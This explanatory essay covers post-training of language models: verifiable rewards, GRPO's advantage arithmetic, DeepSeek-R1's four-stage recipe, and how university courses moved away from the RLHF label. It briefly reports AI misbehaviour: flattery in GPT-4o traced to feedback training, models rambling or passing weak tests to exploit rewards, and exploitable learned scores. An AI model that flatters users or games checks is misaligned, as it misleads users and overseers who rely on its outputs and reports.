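A reward model estimates whether people would like an answer. For some tasks, a program can instead check whether the answer is right, by comparing a number with the solution or by running code on tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in their Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024. Others had trained models on checked answers since at least 2022,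 though on a smaller scale or with some loss of the model's other abilities.

During training, the model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. Training later returns to the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. Lambert finds it remarkable that such a simple procedure also improves the model's answers to problems that were not in its training data.

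GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is one way to do the update. It comes from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training then raises the probability of each token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of each token in the wrong ones.

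If only one of the four is correct, the average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all four are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Many developers therefore sample answers in advance and keep only the problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

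The reason is the same as for close calls between two answers. When a share p of the answers is correct, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), which is also the formula for the information in a comparison.

Most of this is the simple method that Mu taught in 2023. The shifted scores of Mu's two earthquake summaries were 3.4 and −3.4, and dividing them by their standard deviation would give GRPO's +1 and −1. Like PPO, GRPO limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. With a typical limit of 20%, a token in a correct answer gets no further push from that batch once it has become 1.2 times as probable as before.

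GRPO also needs less computing power than PPO, because the group's average score replaces the network that estimates how well a half-written answer will score. When an automatic check replaces the reward model as well, the only models left are the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty. But the algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices, so a developer can also run GRPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

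The standard version averages an answer's contribution over its tokens, so it penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens contributes −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens contributes only −0.001. This can encourage a model to ramble when it can't solve a problem, a flaw similar to RLHF's preference for long answers. Later variants change the averaging to avoid this.

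### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

OpenAI's o1 had shown in 2024 that a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve harder problems by first writing out a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of training popular because the company published the weights and a description of the recipe, though not the data. As Lambert describes it, the recipe had four stages:

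1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning, which it had taken from an earlier experimental model and heavily filtered.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on reasoning problems until the model stopped improving.
3. It sampled answers from the result, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general requests.
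4. It finished with more reinforcement learning, using automatic checks for reasoning and reward models of people's preferences for everything else.

InstructGPT's method is still recognisable in this list, but human preferences have moved to the last stage, where they polish a model that has learned to reason by other means. Tülu 3, released two months earlier, falls between the two:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
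|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | About 13,000, written by labellers | About 1 million, mostly synthetic | Over 100,000, then about 800,000 |
| Preferences | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 1 million pairs | Reward models in the last stage |
| Automatic checks | None | About 10,000 prompts | The main stage of reinforcement learning |

R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 processor-hours, or 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used to train the base model. For InstructGPT, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3. The share has kept growing. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3.1 Think, an open reasoning model from December 2025, on about 200 processors for four weeks. Universities that use a program to mark answers don't have to pay labellers, but few can spare that many processors for a month.

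Other developers followed quickly. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025, including R1's. Many of these projects dropped the KL penalty, partly because an automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned score. This fits the earlier findings by Gao and colleagues, since a penalty that only limits the damage from a wrong reward is mostly a hindrance when the reward is reliable. But automatic checks can also be wrong, for example when a program that does not work passes a weak set of tests.

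### How the name changed

Early in 2023, "RLHF" could stand for nearly everything that happened to a language model after its initial training. That became less and less accurate. DPO removed the reinforcement learning, AI judges replaced many of the humans, and verifiable rewards did without preferences. Lambert, in the lecture *Overview*, dates the change of focus to 2024, before R1 came out. By then, he says, people saw RLHF as one tool among several "that you may not even need". His rough chronology has a different main interest for each year:

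- 2023: imitation training for chatbots, and attempts to reproduce RLHF
- 2024: DPO, with more stages of training
- 2025: verifiable rewards and complicated recipes
- 2026: training agents that act over many steps

Lecture titles changed a little later. Archit Sharma, one of the inventors of DPO, gave a guest lecture in Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course two years running, both times with slides based on those from CS224N. The first lecture was titled *RL for LLMs*, with the subtitle "Preference Optimization" (Sharma, 2025). The second was titled *The Post-Training Frontier*, with RLHF and DPO in the subtitle (Sharma, 2026).

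Whole courses followed, including UT Austin's *Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which Chan Young Park taught for the first time that autumn in the School of Information. Park had given a guest lecture with the same title at Georgia Tech in April. Park (2026), in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, asked what had happened between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and answered "Post-training!" The agenda went from imitation through RLHF and DPO to AI feedback and verifiable rewards. The University of Illinois' *LLM Post pretraining* (2026) includes preference learning as one topic among several. According to its description, the course covers this subject because good open models let researchers try out ideas without the resources to train a model from scratch.

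The wider name also reflects the outcome of an old argument about how much post-training matters. Lambert considers Zhou and colleagues wrong to have claimed in 2023 that a model needs only the right format after its initial training. If they were right, post-training would hardly be worth a course. He points out that a base model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also improves on a broad set of other reasoning tests. The Allen Institute once raised a small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing only its post-training. That result doesn't settle the matter, because better post-training may only have brought out knowledge the model already had. Lambert once saw post-training in much the same way, but now thinks this view fits light post-training better than the large runs of the leading laboratories.

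Lambert admits that his book's title has become "a little outdated", which he blames partly on the publishing process. The training recipe also kept changing while the book was in production, and at the last moment he added a section on distillation, in which one model learns from others. Several developers now train separate specialist models, for example in coding, and then train a single model to learn from all of them, as was done for Kimi K3 with nine specialists.

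### Where human feedback remains

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. A program can test whether code runs, but it can't grade a letter of condolence or decide how firmly to disagree with a user. University lecturers in 2026 therefore matched training methods to types of task. The University of Mannheim's *Post-Training and Efficient Adaptation* (2026) teaches the use of human preferences for style, helpfulness and safety, and verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and tool use, adding that developers can mix the two. In *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, a lecture at Linköping University in Sweden, Heintz (2026) recommends preference training for general quality and safety, with further reinforcement learning wherever strong rewards exist.

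Lambert also describes using human feedback to shape a chatbot's character and fit it to a company's product. This may be its most commercially important use, and it is also the source of GPT-4o's flattery. Lambert tells students that much of the feedback now comes from AI, so the word "human" can be misleading. A developer who uses an AI judge still has to decide what counts as a good answer and check whether people agree with the judge.

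### A passing name or a lasting subject?

There is a good case that RLHF was a name for one recipe during one period. Few developers now follow InstructGPT's three steps as OpenAI described them. The abbreviation is disappearing from titles, and Nathan Lambert, who wrote the main book about RLHF, regrets using it. The method takes up a quarter of an introductory lecture and part of one session in an eighteen-session course. In Lambert's account, companies invested in reinforcement learning for language models because of RLHF, then found other uses for it.

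Courses on human judgement have not shrunk as the name RLHF has become less common. CS329H spent one session on RLHF for language models in 2023 and part of one in 2026, so most of the course never depended on that method. Its material on mixed populations, choosing questions and combining votes applies to any system that learns from choices, whether it uses PPO, DPO or a future method. Much of it also applies to AI judges, because they too compare answers and have biases.

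Some of the older work may become more useful. InstructGPT treated a whole answer as a single decision, which let language-model researchers ignore much of what the robotics community knew about long sequences of actions. An agent that browses websites and runs programs makes many decisions, each of which affects the next. RLHF had done without discounting, the standard way to weigh early rewards against late ones, but Lambert expects it to become relevant again for such agents. People will also have to judge much longer pieces of work, most of which they can't see.

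The evidence from teaching therefore suggests that the study of human judgement will outlast the RLHF recipe, but it comes from only a few courses, mostly at American universities. CS329H's teachers built it around choice theory from the start, so its survival is weak evidence of demand for RLHF itself. The growth of verifiable rewards could also draw students and money towards problems with checkable answers, because progress on them is easier to measure. UMass Amherst's course already has fewer sessions on preferences than in 2024, although most of what replaced them was safety research.
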